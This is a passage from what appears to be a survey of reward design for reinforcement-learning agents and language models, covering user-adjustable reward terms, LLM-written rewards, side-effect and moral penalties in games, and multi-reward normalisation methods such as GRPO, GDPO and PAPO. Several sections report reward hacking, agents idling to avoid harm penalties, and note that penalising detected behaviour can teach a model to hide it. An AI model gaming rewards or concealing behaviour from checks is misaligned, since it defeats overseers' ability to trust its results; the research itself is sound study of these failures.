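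The value of λ still mattered. The car improved enough with λ = 2 but not with 0.5 or 1. On the grid, 0.1 worked better than 0.2, and the researchers suspect the larger penalty also discouraged good actions.

In these tests, a program took the place of the user and marked the faults by applying an exact rule. A real user could get tired or change their mind, and with the driving system might have to watch 500 episodes, ten in each of 50 rounds. Someone who can state a rule as exactly as "more than five orders in a week" has also already done most of the work of writing a detector. The method would be most useful to people who can't state the rule, but the tests didn't cover them.

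### Changing the weights after training

Description and correction both require retraining whenever the user wants something different. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, avoid this by training one policy for many weightings of the reward terms and letting the user choose a weighting after training. They call the method behaviour shaping, although its terms are meant to change the final behaviour. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* uses the same idea to produce a range of driving styles.

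The test used a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which a person and an AI cook make onion soup together. Both receive a reward of 1 for each dish either one delivers. Three added terms apply to the AI cook's own actions: putting onions in the pot, putting soup on a plate and delivering it. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a random weight, possibly negative, for each term and gives the weights to the policy as input. After training, "encourage" sets a term's weight to 1, "neutral" to 0 and "discourage" to −1.

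With a weight of −1 on deliveries, the AI cook gets a reward of 1 − 1 = 0 for delivering a dish itself but still gets 1 when the person delivers it. The AI therefore has a reason to leave deliveries to the person while still helping to make the soup.

In a first study with 59 people, McDonald and Gonzalez hid the controls and left every weight at zero. On four of the five kitchen layouts, people delivered more dishes with this cook than with one trained the usual way, with copies of itself. They also mostly preferred it. Training with many different weights had probably prepared it for different partners. The exception was a layout in which one cook does all three rewarded actions and the other only passes supplies. There, changing the weights had little effect on the second cook's behaviour.

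A second study let people use the controls. Each of 116 participants played with a cook they could adjust, one whose settings they could see but not change, and one whose settings were hidden. After each round they rated the cook on a 21-step scale. The researchers adjusted the ratings for the number of dishes, the layout and the settings.

Seeing the settings raised ratings of the cook's predictability by 1.76 points. Being able to change them didn't raise predictability further, but it raised ratings of effectiveness by 0.94 points and of enjoyment by 0.83. One extra dish raised the effectiveness rating by 0.64, so being able to change the settings raised it by about as much as one and a half extra dishes. When a cook ignored its settings, people lowered their ratings more if they had chosen those settings themselves.

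Most participants chose the adjustable partner for a final round. On three layouts, they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, even though other settings scored at least as well and they earned a bonus for every dish. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people gave up some performance for a more predictable partner. That is plausible, but participants may not have known which of the nine settings scored best, since they had tried the controls for only three rounds on each layout.

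Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, offer similar control over qualities that are harder to program, such as how softly a robot moves or how long its steps are. The user watches the robot and asks for more or less of a quality, and about ten rounds were enough. Their system learns the whole reward from around 200 labelled clips instead of adding a term to a task reward. In both systems, a user can easily adjust only the qualities that someone prepared beforehand, so a person who wants the AI cook to keep out of the way has no setting for it.

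### How machine-written rewards fail

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong when a language model writes an added reward term. The terms in the study were meant only to speed up learning, but the same mistakes could occur in a term for style. In most tests, an agent moved through a small grid and received a reward only at the end, for example after finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal.

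One of the most damaging faults was rewarding the agent for something it could do at every step. One term written by Claude Haiku gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward, so the agent walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Another common fault was misunderstanding the simulator, such as by treating the code for "turn left" as a direction of travel. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to have much effect.

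A program looked for these faults by training the agent for 500 episodes and comparing its average reward with its success rate. An average above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggested that the agent was collecting bonuses without doing the task. If both were below 0.1, the term was probably too weak. The language model then received its previous code, the results, any warnings and a list of common mistakes, and wrote a new version.

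In one run, the first version of the reward gave the agent 0.01 for every step on which it held the key and hadn't yet opened the door. Opening the door gave a single reward of 0.25 and stopped the per-step reward, so the agent could earn just as much by holding the key for 25 steps. It succeeded in 29% of the trial episodes. The second version removed the per-step reward, and the success rate rose to 67%. The rate reached 78% with the third version, and 99% for an agent fully trained on the final version.

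The average success rates over ten runs show that revision often helped, but also that some tasks were better left alone:

| Task | No added term | Single attempt | With revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, large grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key and corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

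Further tests showed that the specific diagnosis accounted for only part of the improvement. When the language model received the results with no information about common mistakes, success fell to 68.6% on the key-and-door task and 11.5% on the corridor task. When it also received the general list of common mistakes, but no specific warnings, success rose to 87.6% and 70.7%. The researchers couldn't reliably distinguish those results from the full method's.

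They then gave the language model the list and a complete description of the simulator before its first attempt. None of the resulting terms used a nonexistent variable or an invalid action. Revision no longer gave a statistically reliable improvement in any of the six comparisons, which covered three language models on two tasks. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the first attempt already succeeded 99.5% of the time on the key-and-door task. Users of such a system should therefore put the warnings in the first prompt before trying a more elaborate cycle of repairs.

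The diagnosis can also make training worse. Wang and colleagues applied it to simulated robots that learn to run or hop. These robots have no goal to reach, so their success rate was always recorded as zero. Because the reward was high, the program reported reward hacking in every round, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. The hopping robot ended with an average return of 525, against 882 for one trained for the same number of episodes on the simulator's own reward. Replacing the faulty check stopped the false alarms but didn't produce a reliable improvement.

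### What people's ratings can show

In the grid tasks, whether the agent reaches the goal is a measure of success that doesn't depend on the added term. A wish about style often has no such measure, so researchers ask people to judge the result.

Qian and colleagues showed videos to 30 people, 15 for the rescue robot and 15 for the cook, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how well each agent followed the written instructions. The robots trained with two-level terms averaged 4.76 for delivery order, against 2.42 with flat terms. For chopping order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. The ratings for avoiding danger zones were similar. The videos showed only agents that had completed their task, so the ratings don't reflect how often an added term prevented this.

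These ratings are good evidence because anyone can see the order of deliveries in a video, and the ratings for order match the simulator's record. Every rater gave full marks for delivery order to 76.9% of the two-level policies, and the same share earned the highest possible score in the simulator. For chopping, the shares were 71.4% from the raters and 92.9% in the simulator, so the raters were either stricter or less accurate.

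Leg coordination is harder to judge by eye. Sadikoglu and colleagues showed people pairs of videos, one from ROOT and one from an earlier method. Excluding ties, people preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the behaviour (50% would mean no preference). These figures combine all five earlier methods, some of which had almost completely failed. On the crab crawl, two of the five scored below 2% on the simulator's measure, while the best scored 65.2% and ROOT scored 47.7%. People may therefore have preferred the best earlier method to ROOT, even though they preferred ROOT overall.

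Video models disagreed with the simulator even more sharply on the trot:

| Method | Rating by video models | Simulator's score |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% |
| Language2Reward | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |

Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that the ratings alone can't establish that the legs are coordinated correctly. But the simulator's score can also mislead, because it multiplies separate scores for staying upright, keeping to the requested speed, coordinating the legs and moving smoothly. A robot that trots perfectly at the wrong speed can therefore score close to zero. Reporting leg coordination separately would show which of the two measures was misleading.

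Ratings also tend to miss rare faults. If a robot enters a danger zone on one delivery in 50, a person who watches four deliveries has about an 8% chance of seeing it. A program that counts entries over thousands of deliveries would easily detect the fault.

For a wish such as "walk more softly", though, no count can replace the user's judgement, because the user decides what is soft enough. The best evidence would be a rating from the person who made the request. The raters of L2HR and ROOT judged how well robots followed instructions that someone else had written. McDonald and Gonzalez did ask people about settings they had chosen themselves, but mainly to learn how they felt about their partner, and people can enjoy working with a partner that doesn't do what they asked.

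## Penalties for harm and rule-breaking in games

It is harder to write a reward term for avoiding harm than for making a robot walk softly. A person can watch the robot and judge its walk, but a system can do harm in more ways than anyone can list. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in games, where mistakes have no real consequences. Some penalise large changes to the agent's surroundings, others train a classifier to recognise harmful actions, and others write a single moral rule into the reward.

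### Penalising side effects without a list

A designer can easily reward a robot for cleaning a dining room but can't foresee everything it might break on the way. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in 2019, penalises such side effects without naming any of them. It gives the agent some auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with its task, and subtracts a penalty when an action changes how well the agent could achieve them:

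R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the Q-value (the best expected return) of action a for auxiliary goal i alone, and Qᵢ(s, nothing) is the Q-value of doing nothing for one step. The average is over all auxiliary goals.

Suppose the delivery robot's two auxiliary goals are to be near the gate and to have as much red in view as possible. Crushing a bed of tulips doesn't affect the value of the first goal but lowers the value of the second from 20 to 4. The average change is 8, so the penalty is 8λ, even though nobody specified that flowers matter.

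The penalty for a step along the path is small, because the robot can step back. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) prove a limit on how much a goal's value can differ between two states. With auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 and their discount factor of 0.97, a goal is worth at most about 33. Its value differs by at most 1 between two states if the agent can reliably move from either to the other in one step, and by up to about 26 if the trip takes 50 steps.

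*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the game that was the standard test for side effects at the time. The paper warned that AUP needed more research before it could work in such a large, changing world. The game takes place on a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Most levels also contain fragile green patterns, which do not affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

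Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal and didn't choose what it meant. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a network learned to compress its view of the game into one number, and the goal was to make that number large. The agent spent the next million steps learning the values for this goal. Only then did it train on the task itself, with λ rising from 0.001 to 0.1. These are the results compared with the same algorithm without a penalty:

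| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

Agents trained with a simpler penalty, on every cell that differed from its starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. In the third task they usually earned none, because yellow cells keep appearing whatever the agent does, so it can't keep the world as it was. AUP avoids this problem by comparing each action with doing nothing.

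*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out a gap in AUP, which protects the agent's own options but not other people's. If a robot leaves a crate in front of someone's door, the penalty is small because the robot can move the crate back at any time, but the person inside can't get out. It is also unclear why one auxiliary goal worked better in SafeLife than four or eight, since more goals had helped in the earlier toy environments. Turner and colleagues suspect that breaking things lowers the value of most goals at once, which would explain why one goal is enough but not why more goals worked less well.

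### Labelling harm in text adventures

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, started from people's moral judgements instead. They used 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s games company, in which the player types actions such as "open the door". Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling every morally significant event. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale of 1 to 3. Killing a person is rated 3, theft 2, and lying or trespassing 1.

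The games' own scores are a poor measure of moral conduct. When human experts played through the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were labelled immoral.

The basic agent uses a language model to propose actions and learns a Q-value for each. Hendrycks and colleagues steered it with a classifier trained on everyday moral judgements. Whenever the classifier rated an action immoral, the program subtracted 10 from the action's Q-value, which in effect banned it. They compared this with reward augmentation, in which each such action subtracted 0.5 from the reward. They also tried both methods with the students' labels in place of the classifier. The harm score adds up the seriousness of everything the agent did to others in an episode:

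| Method | Harm score | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Q-value penalty, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward penalty, true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Q-value penalty, true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

With the classifier, the Q-value penalty reduced harm by 39% and barely lowered the score. Better detection mattered more than the choice of method, since even the reward penalty did better with true labels than the Q-value penalty with the classifier.

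The published results include only one size of reward penalty, so a larger one might have closed the gap. An agent that loses 0.5 for an action can still come out ahead if the game offers enough points in return, while a deduction of 10 almost rules the action out. The comparison therefore doesn't show that changing the reward is inherently weaker.

Another reason the penalty lowered scores so little is that the agents played poorly. They started at five different points in each game and earned, on average, less than 4% of the remaining points. The experts' walkthroughs complete every game with few unnecessary immoral actions, yet their average harm score is 14.12. Some of these games probably can't be finished without doing harm, so the same penalty might lower a stronger player's score more.

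### Changing the reward or changing the choice

A reward penalty changes what the agent learns to aim for. If a gardener penalises trampled flowers during training, a delivery robot learns to take a detour from the start. The gardener could instead train the robot on the original reward and block any step onto the flowers after training. The robot would then still walk to the edge of the flower bed and have to find a way round from there, but the gardener could change the rule without retraining it.

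MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, allows larger-scale tests of such methods. It contains 134 text games in which the player chooses from a list of actions. Its labels cover 13 kinds of ethical violation, including deception, killing, stealing and broken promises. Other labels measure four kinds of power, such as money and social influence, and harm to other characters' well-being.

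Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared two ways of steering agents on ten of these games. One, from the original benchmark, subtracts a penalty from the Q-values of harmful actions during training. Their own method, test-time policy shaping, leaves the trained agent alone and mixes its choices with a classifier's:

probability of an action = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

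At α = 0 the agent plays as trained, and at α = 1 the classifier makes every choice. Neither method changes the reward, so neither is reward augmentation in the strict sense. The results give points as a share of those available, and violations relative to random play:

| Agent | Points | All violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0% | 100 |
| Trained on points alone | 29.7% | 162 |
| Q-value penalty during training | 27.7% | 106 |
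| Steered afterwards, α = 0.2 | 19.2% | 106 |
| Steered afterwards, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 |
| Steered afterwards, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 |
| Chooses by the true labels | 13.1% | 82 |

Training on points alone led to 62% more violations than random play. The benchmark is known for this trade-off, which arises partly because the agent must commit a violation to make progress in some scenes. Applying the penalty during training removed about nine-tenths of these extra violations and kept 93% of the points. Steering the agent after training with α = 0.2 led to about the same number of violations but kept only 65% of the points. At α = 1, the steered agent scored no better than random play.

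The formula suggests that the agent can lose points even when no harm is at stake, although Mujtaba and colleagues describe the loss as a necessary trade-off between reward and ethical behaviour. Suppose a scene offers three harmless actions, only one of which advances the game, and the trained agent always picks that one. The classifier rates all three equally, so it gives each a probability of one third. At α = 0.5, the agent now makes the right move only two-thirds of the time, without preventing any harm. If the trained agent's preferred action is a killing, it still kills half the time at the same setting.

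Their reverse experiment supports this explanation. When they steered the agents towards violations, the agents scored 19.3% at α = 0.2 and 14.4% at α = 0.8, nearly as low as the 19.2% and 13.0% they scored when steered away from violations. Most of the loss seems to come from the mixing itself. A method that intervened only on harmful actions, as the Q-value penalties do, might keep more of the score.

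Test-time steering does better than the training penalty on the violation it targets. With α = 1, agents steered away from killing killed half as often as random players, while agents trained with the penalty killed about as often as random players. For deception, the rates were 65% and 98% of the random players' rate. The totals in the table are less favourable to test-time steering because they average over agents that each avoided only one kind of violation or harm.

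### What a harm classifier misses

The classifier in the Infocom experiments received only the action, in the form "I open the door", so it could not distinguish the player's door from a stranger's. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a reward penalty can do better in such cases because a designer can apply it after the consequences are known.

Mujtaba and colleagues gave their classifiers the scene as well as the action, and the classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy. But accuracy is misleading here because harmful actions are rare. The classifier for killing caught 94% of killings, but judging by its published scores, only about one in nine of the actions it flagged was a killing. The classifier for unfair treatment missed a third of the cases, and only about one in 75 of its flags was correct. The researchers accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer harmful actions, reasoning that a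 false alarm only makes the agent more cautious. In a reward, however, enough false alarms can make the whole task not worth doing, as happened with the gardener's faulty camera.

Even an accurate classifier detects only the harms on its list, and avoiding one harm can lead to another. In some MACHIAVELLI scenes, the alternative to killing may be deception. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm tended to fall as deception and spying rose, so a designer who penalises only killing may get an agent that lies more.

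Penalising what a detector sees can also teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it.

### A moral rule in the prisoner's dilemma

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that language-model agents often failed to act morally in games where doing so lowered their payoff, even when the prompt made the moral context explicit. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, instead used the reward to train a model to behave morally.

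They used Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, and the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always pays a player more in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate. The researchers tried a duty-based term, which subtracts 3 if the model defects against a player who cooperated in the previous round. They also tried a welfare-based reward, which adds the other player's payoff to the model's own. These are the model's rewards for one round, assuming that the other player cooperated in the round before:

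| This round | Game payoff | With duty penalty | With the other's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Only the model defects | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Only the other player defects | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | −2 | 2 |

On the game payoff alone, defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does. With either the duty penalty or the welfare-based reward added, cooperating earns 2 more. But once the other player has defected, the duty penalty no longer applies, so defecting earns 1 more, as before, while the welfare-based reward still favours cooperation.

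The model trained against an opponent that copied its previous move. When its only reward was the game payoff, it learned to defect. This was a poor strategy even for a selfish player, since steady cooperation against this opponent earns 3 per round and steady defection only 1. Training probably rewarded each move separately, so the model didn't learn that defecting would lower its later payoffs.

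With the duty penalty added to the payoff, the model learned not to defect against a cooperator but still sometimes defected in other cases. With the welfare-based reward, it learned to cooperate. When the duty term replaced the game payoff instead of augmenting it, the model almost never broke the rule and came to cooperate in general, though the rule didn't require this.

To see whether a model could unlearn selfish play, Tennant and colleagues trained it on the game payoff for 500 episodes and then on one of the two purely moral rewards for another 500. It became more cooperative, but by the end of training it cooperated less than models that had received a moral reward from the start. In later tests, the two kinds of model played similarly.

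The researchers then tested the models on four other two-player games, with new names for the moves. The duty-based model applied its rule in all of them and almost never defected against a cooperator. The welfare-based model cooperated whatever the payoffs were. In one of the new games, the players get 4 each if both defect and only 1 each if both cooperate, so cooperating reduced the total welfare it had been rewarded for. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating also maximises the total, and the model had learned the simpler rule of always cooperating.

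Some of what the model learned was also tied to particular words. When the researchers kept the names of the moves from training but swapped their meanings, the model's behaviour changed, because it couldn't apply what it had learned in reverse. The training also affected its answers to unrelated prompts, especially ones that mentioned a game.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to show real generalisation. Later work partly supports both sides. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training with moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated environments, but only with public goods games, in which a group decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. Two-player games of reciprocity did not have this effect. The prisoner's dilemma is such a game, so a model trained on it alone may not behave better elsewhere.

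### Choosing the rule, and keeping the agent active

Each of these penalties reflects someone's moral judgement. The students who labelled the Infocom games marked an event as significant if it was significant under any of five traditions in ethics and law. This makes the labels broad but doesn't determine how to weigh them. Adding up degrees of seriousness makes three lies count as much as one murder. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a user could weight murder a hundred times more heavily than theft, and they strongly discourage using their labels in deployed systems.

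The choice of moral theory also affects which harms a penalty prevents. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced their classifier with one that predicted how pleasant a situation would be, the total harm score rose from 1.90 to 2.44, but the part from the most serious acts, such as killing, fell from 0.054 to 0.040. A designer therefore has to decide whether reducing total harm or the most serious harm matters more.

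Tennant and colleagues argue for writing the moral rule into the reward explicitly, because the values a model learns from people's ratings are hidden from inspection. Mujtaba and colleagues want the rule to stay adjustable, since values differ between cultures and uses. But people with bad intentions could adjust it too. When the researchers steered agents trained with the harm penalty towards deception, the agents' deception score rose from 98 to 162.

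An agent can easily comply with a rule against harm by doing nothing. AUP compares every action with inaction, so it never penalizes inaction. When Turner and colleagues raised λ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving. They suggest raising λ gradually during training, as Knox and colleagues did for collision penalties. An agent that stands still would also get a perfect harm score in the Infocom games, even if it ignored someone who needed help.

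A designer can avoid this by ranking the two aims instead of adding them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes two opposite rankings. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose that no other goal should ever overrule a check against violating human rights. With that ranking, a check that flagged every action as dangerous would stop all work. Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first and let the agent reduce side effects only within a slack, which is the amount of task performance the user is willing to lose. In the garden, a slack of 3 would allow the detour, which returns 3 instead of 6, but not staying put, which returns 0.

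## Language models: length and format rewards added to correctness

Developers who train a language model to answer briefly usually put correctness first and brevity second. They also put correctness ahead of format, which matters when another program has to read the answer. But the most common training method adds the rewards together and then rescales the sum, which changes the effect of each reward's weight. In one series of experiments, cutting a weight to a tenth made no difference to the outcome.

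### Scoring answers against each other

Many developers train models on mathematics and programming problems with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question, the model writes several answers and an automatic checker gives each one a reward. The training program then works out each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

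advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and one answer in a group of four is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong answer gets −0.5. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

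Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward, so the advantages would be the same if a right answer earned 100 instead of 1. This is harmless with a single reward but causes problems when a developer adds a second one.

### Different totals, same advantage

NVIDIA's *GDPO* paper (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages stay the same because the standard deviation doubles along with the gap. An answer that is both correct and short therefore gets no more credit than one that is only short.

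Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. Totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of ±0.7071, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.4142. Finally, GDPO rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, training occasionally failed.

Normalising each reward separately also gives more credit for the reward that fewer answers in the group earn. Suppose one of four answers is correct but too long, two are wrong but short, and one is wrong and too long. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.5. GDPO gives the correct answer 0.63 and the short wrong ones 0.37, because one answer was correct and two were short.

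GDPO can't distinguish every combination of rewards. Liu and colleagues give an example in which two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. They state that GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages. With equal weights, however, the advantages from the two rewards cancel, and all three answers get zero under either method.

A shared standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that when one reward rises as another falls, their sum may hardly vary, and dividing by its small standard deviation amplifies noise. Suppose a group has one correct long answer and one wrong short answer, and length has a weight of 0.99. The totals are 1 and 0.99, and GRPO gives advantages of ±0.7071 in favour of the correct answer. At a weight of 1.01, it gives the same advantages in favour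 of the wrong one. GDPO would give about ±0.007 in both cases, before the final rescaling. *CorrGRPO* (2026) instead corrects for the correlation between rewards. Developers can combine it with GDPO, but the combination sometimes only multiplies every advantage by the same number.

### What separate normalisation gained

Liu and colleagues first trained small models to call software tools. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 1 if the output had all the required parts in the right order. These are the averages over five runs for a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

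| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a model twice the size, GDPO's lead shrank to 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

The third row is odd, because leaving out the division should preserve the difference between totals of 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. Another likely cause is the scale of the rewards, since a difference of 1 in format is small next to differences of up to 6 in correctness. When the answers in a group are equally correct, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the format difference, which otherwise stays small.

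In mathematics, they trained three models on 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 answers per problem. A correct answer earned 1, and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens earned another 1. The trade-off was sharpest on AIME, a difficult competition:

| Model | Accuracy: before / GRPO / GDPO | Over the limit: before / GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 23.1% / 29.4% | 91.5% / 10.8% / 6.5% |
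| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 50.2% / 53.1% | 85.6% / 2.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 54.6% / 56.9% | 71.3% / 2.5% / 0.1% |

Both methods made the answers much shorter and lowered accuracy on AIME, though GDPO lowered it less. Across five tests and three models, GDPO kept more answers within the length limit in all 15 comparisons, but it was more accurate in only ten, tied in one and less accurate in four.

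In the smallest model's training curves, the length reward came close to its maximum within about 100 steps with either method, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept rising with GDPO, but with GRPO it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 steps.

### Why a smaller weight may not help

Liu and colleagues tested whether a smaller weight on length would fix the problem in the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model clearly started to write longer answers again only when the weight was lowered to 0.25. They conclude that a model tends to maximise the easier reward unless the weights differ enough to make up for the difference in difficulty.

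*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that helps explain this. In the simplest case it analyses, the push that training gives an answer equals the answer's current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. A common answer with a modest reward can therefore get a bigger push than a rare answer with a high reward.

Suppose that 80% of a model's answers to a hard problem are long and wrong, 19% are short and wrong, and 1% are short and correct. With this formula, which leaves out GRPO's division, the pushes are:

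| Weight on length | Short and wrong | Short and correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.018 |
| 0.25 | 0.036 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| 1, paid only for correct answers | −0.004 | 0.020 |

When the length reward has a weight of 1, training pushes the model towards short wrong answers eight times as hard as towards correct ones. At a weight of 0.25, it still pushes three times as hard. Correct answers get the stronger push only when the weight is below about 0.08, and at that level the length reward does little to encourage short answers.

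Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with a single prompt, that answers with an intermediate reward can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. In experiments with language models, they also find that rewarding partly correct answers can do harm if the model starts out much more likely to give partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

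The last row of the table shows gating, which gives an added reward only when the answer has earned the primary one. A short wrong answer then gets no reward, so the model can't collect the easier reward for brevity without answering correctly.

Liu and colleagues gated the length reward for the 7-billion-parameter model. This raised its accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, above its 55.4% before training, and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO. Averaged over all five tests, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 70.3% with GDPO but stayed at 68.3% with GRPO.

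The gains came with longer answers. The share of AIME answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO and from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO, probably because the gate removes any reason to be brief on a problem that the model never solves. However, with gating, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers, so a developer could choose a trade-off by adjusting the weight, which had hardly worked before.

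In a programming experiment, they gated the length reward but not a third reward, for code that runs without errors. On one set of contest problems, adding this third reward with GDPO cut the share of programs with errors from 13.2% to 2.5%. But the share of test cases passed fell by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points on all four sets of problems. A program can run without errors and still give the wrong output, so here too the model could earn the reward without solving the problem.

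A gate can also depend on length. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models at Apple to describe images, rewarding captions for making accurate claims, for covering what a reference caption covers, and for being well written. A model can cover more by writing more or avoid mistakes by writing less, and an upper limit on length would prevent only the first. They therefore gave the reward for good writing only when the caption's length was within a set range of the reference's.

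They also normalised the rewards separately, which worked better than GRPO. One of their 3-billion-parameter models improved on all three main tests. CapRL, an earlier model of the same size, scored 82.6 against its 75.0 on the test of whether a caption helps to answer questions about the image. But CapRL's captions were more than twice as long, and in direct comparisons of quality it did worse than the untrained model.

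### Softer ways to put correctness first

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, object that gating discards useful information, because it treats a concise wrong answer the same as a rambling one. Adding the advantages instead can cause what they call advantage priority inversion. A large enough positive advantage for length outweighs a wrong answer's negative advantage for correctness, so training encourages the wrong answer.

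Their method, PAPO, published in October, starts from separately normalised advantages. When the two agree in sign, or the correctness advantage is zero, it adds them. When they conflict, it shrinks the correctness advantage instead:

combined = correctness × (1 − tanh(α × |length| / |correctness|))

Here α is the weight on length. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 but never reaches it, so the expression in brackets stays positive. A conflicting length advantage can therefore weaken the correctness advantage but never reverse its sign. The program then normalises the combined advantages within the group again.

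These are the advantages for the four answers from before, with both weights at 1 and without GDPO's final rescaling:

| Answer | GRPO | GDPO | GDPO with gating | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, too long | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.50 | 1.03 |
| Wrong, short (two answers) | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.50 | 0.17 |
| Wrong, too long | −1.50 | −1.37 | −0.50 | −1.37 |

PAPO ranks the short wrong answers above the long wrong one, as intended, and widens their distance from the correct one. But it still gives the short wrong answers a positive advantage. Their values were slightly negative after the tanh step, and the second normalisation raised them above zero by subtracting the group's negative mean. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that signs can change at this step. They guarantee only that no wrong answer ranks above a correct one in the same group, not that training discourages wrong answers, as only gating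 does in this example.

Their results are nonetheless good. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics with a limit of 8,000 tokens:

| Training | Average accuracy | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| GRPO | 51.0% | 81.2% |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% |
| PAPO | 59.9% | 87.6% |

GDPO, which they class as a gating method, did no better than GRPO here. About two-thirds of PAPO's lead over GDPO comes from two years of the AIME competition, which has only 30 problems a year. On the 2024 problems, PAPO solved 21 and GDPO 13. The differences were smaller in a test of tool use, where the added reward was for fewer calls. PAPO answered 89.9% of questions correctly, GRPO 87.7% and GDPO 86.9%.

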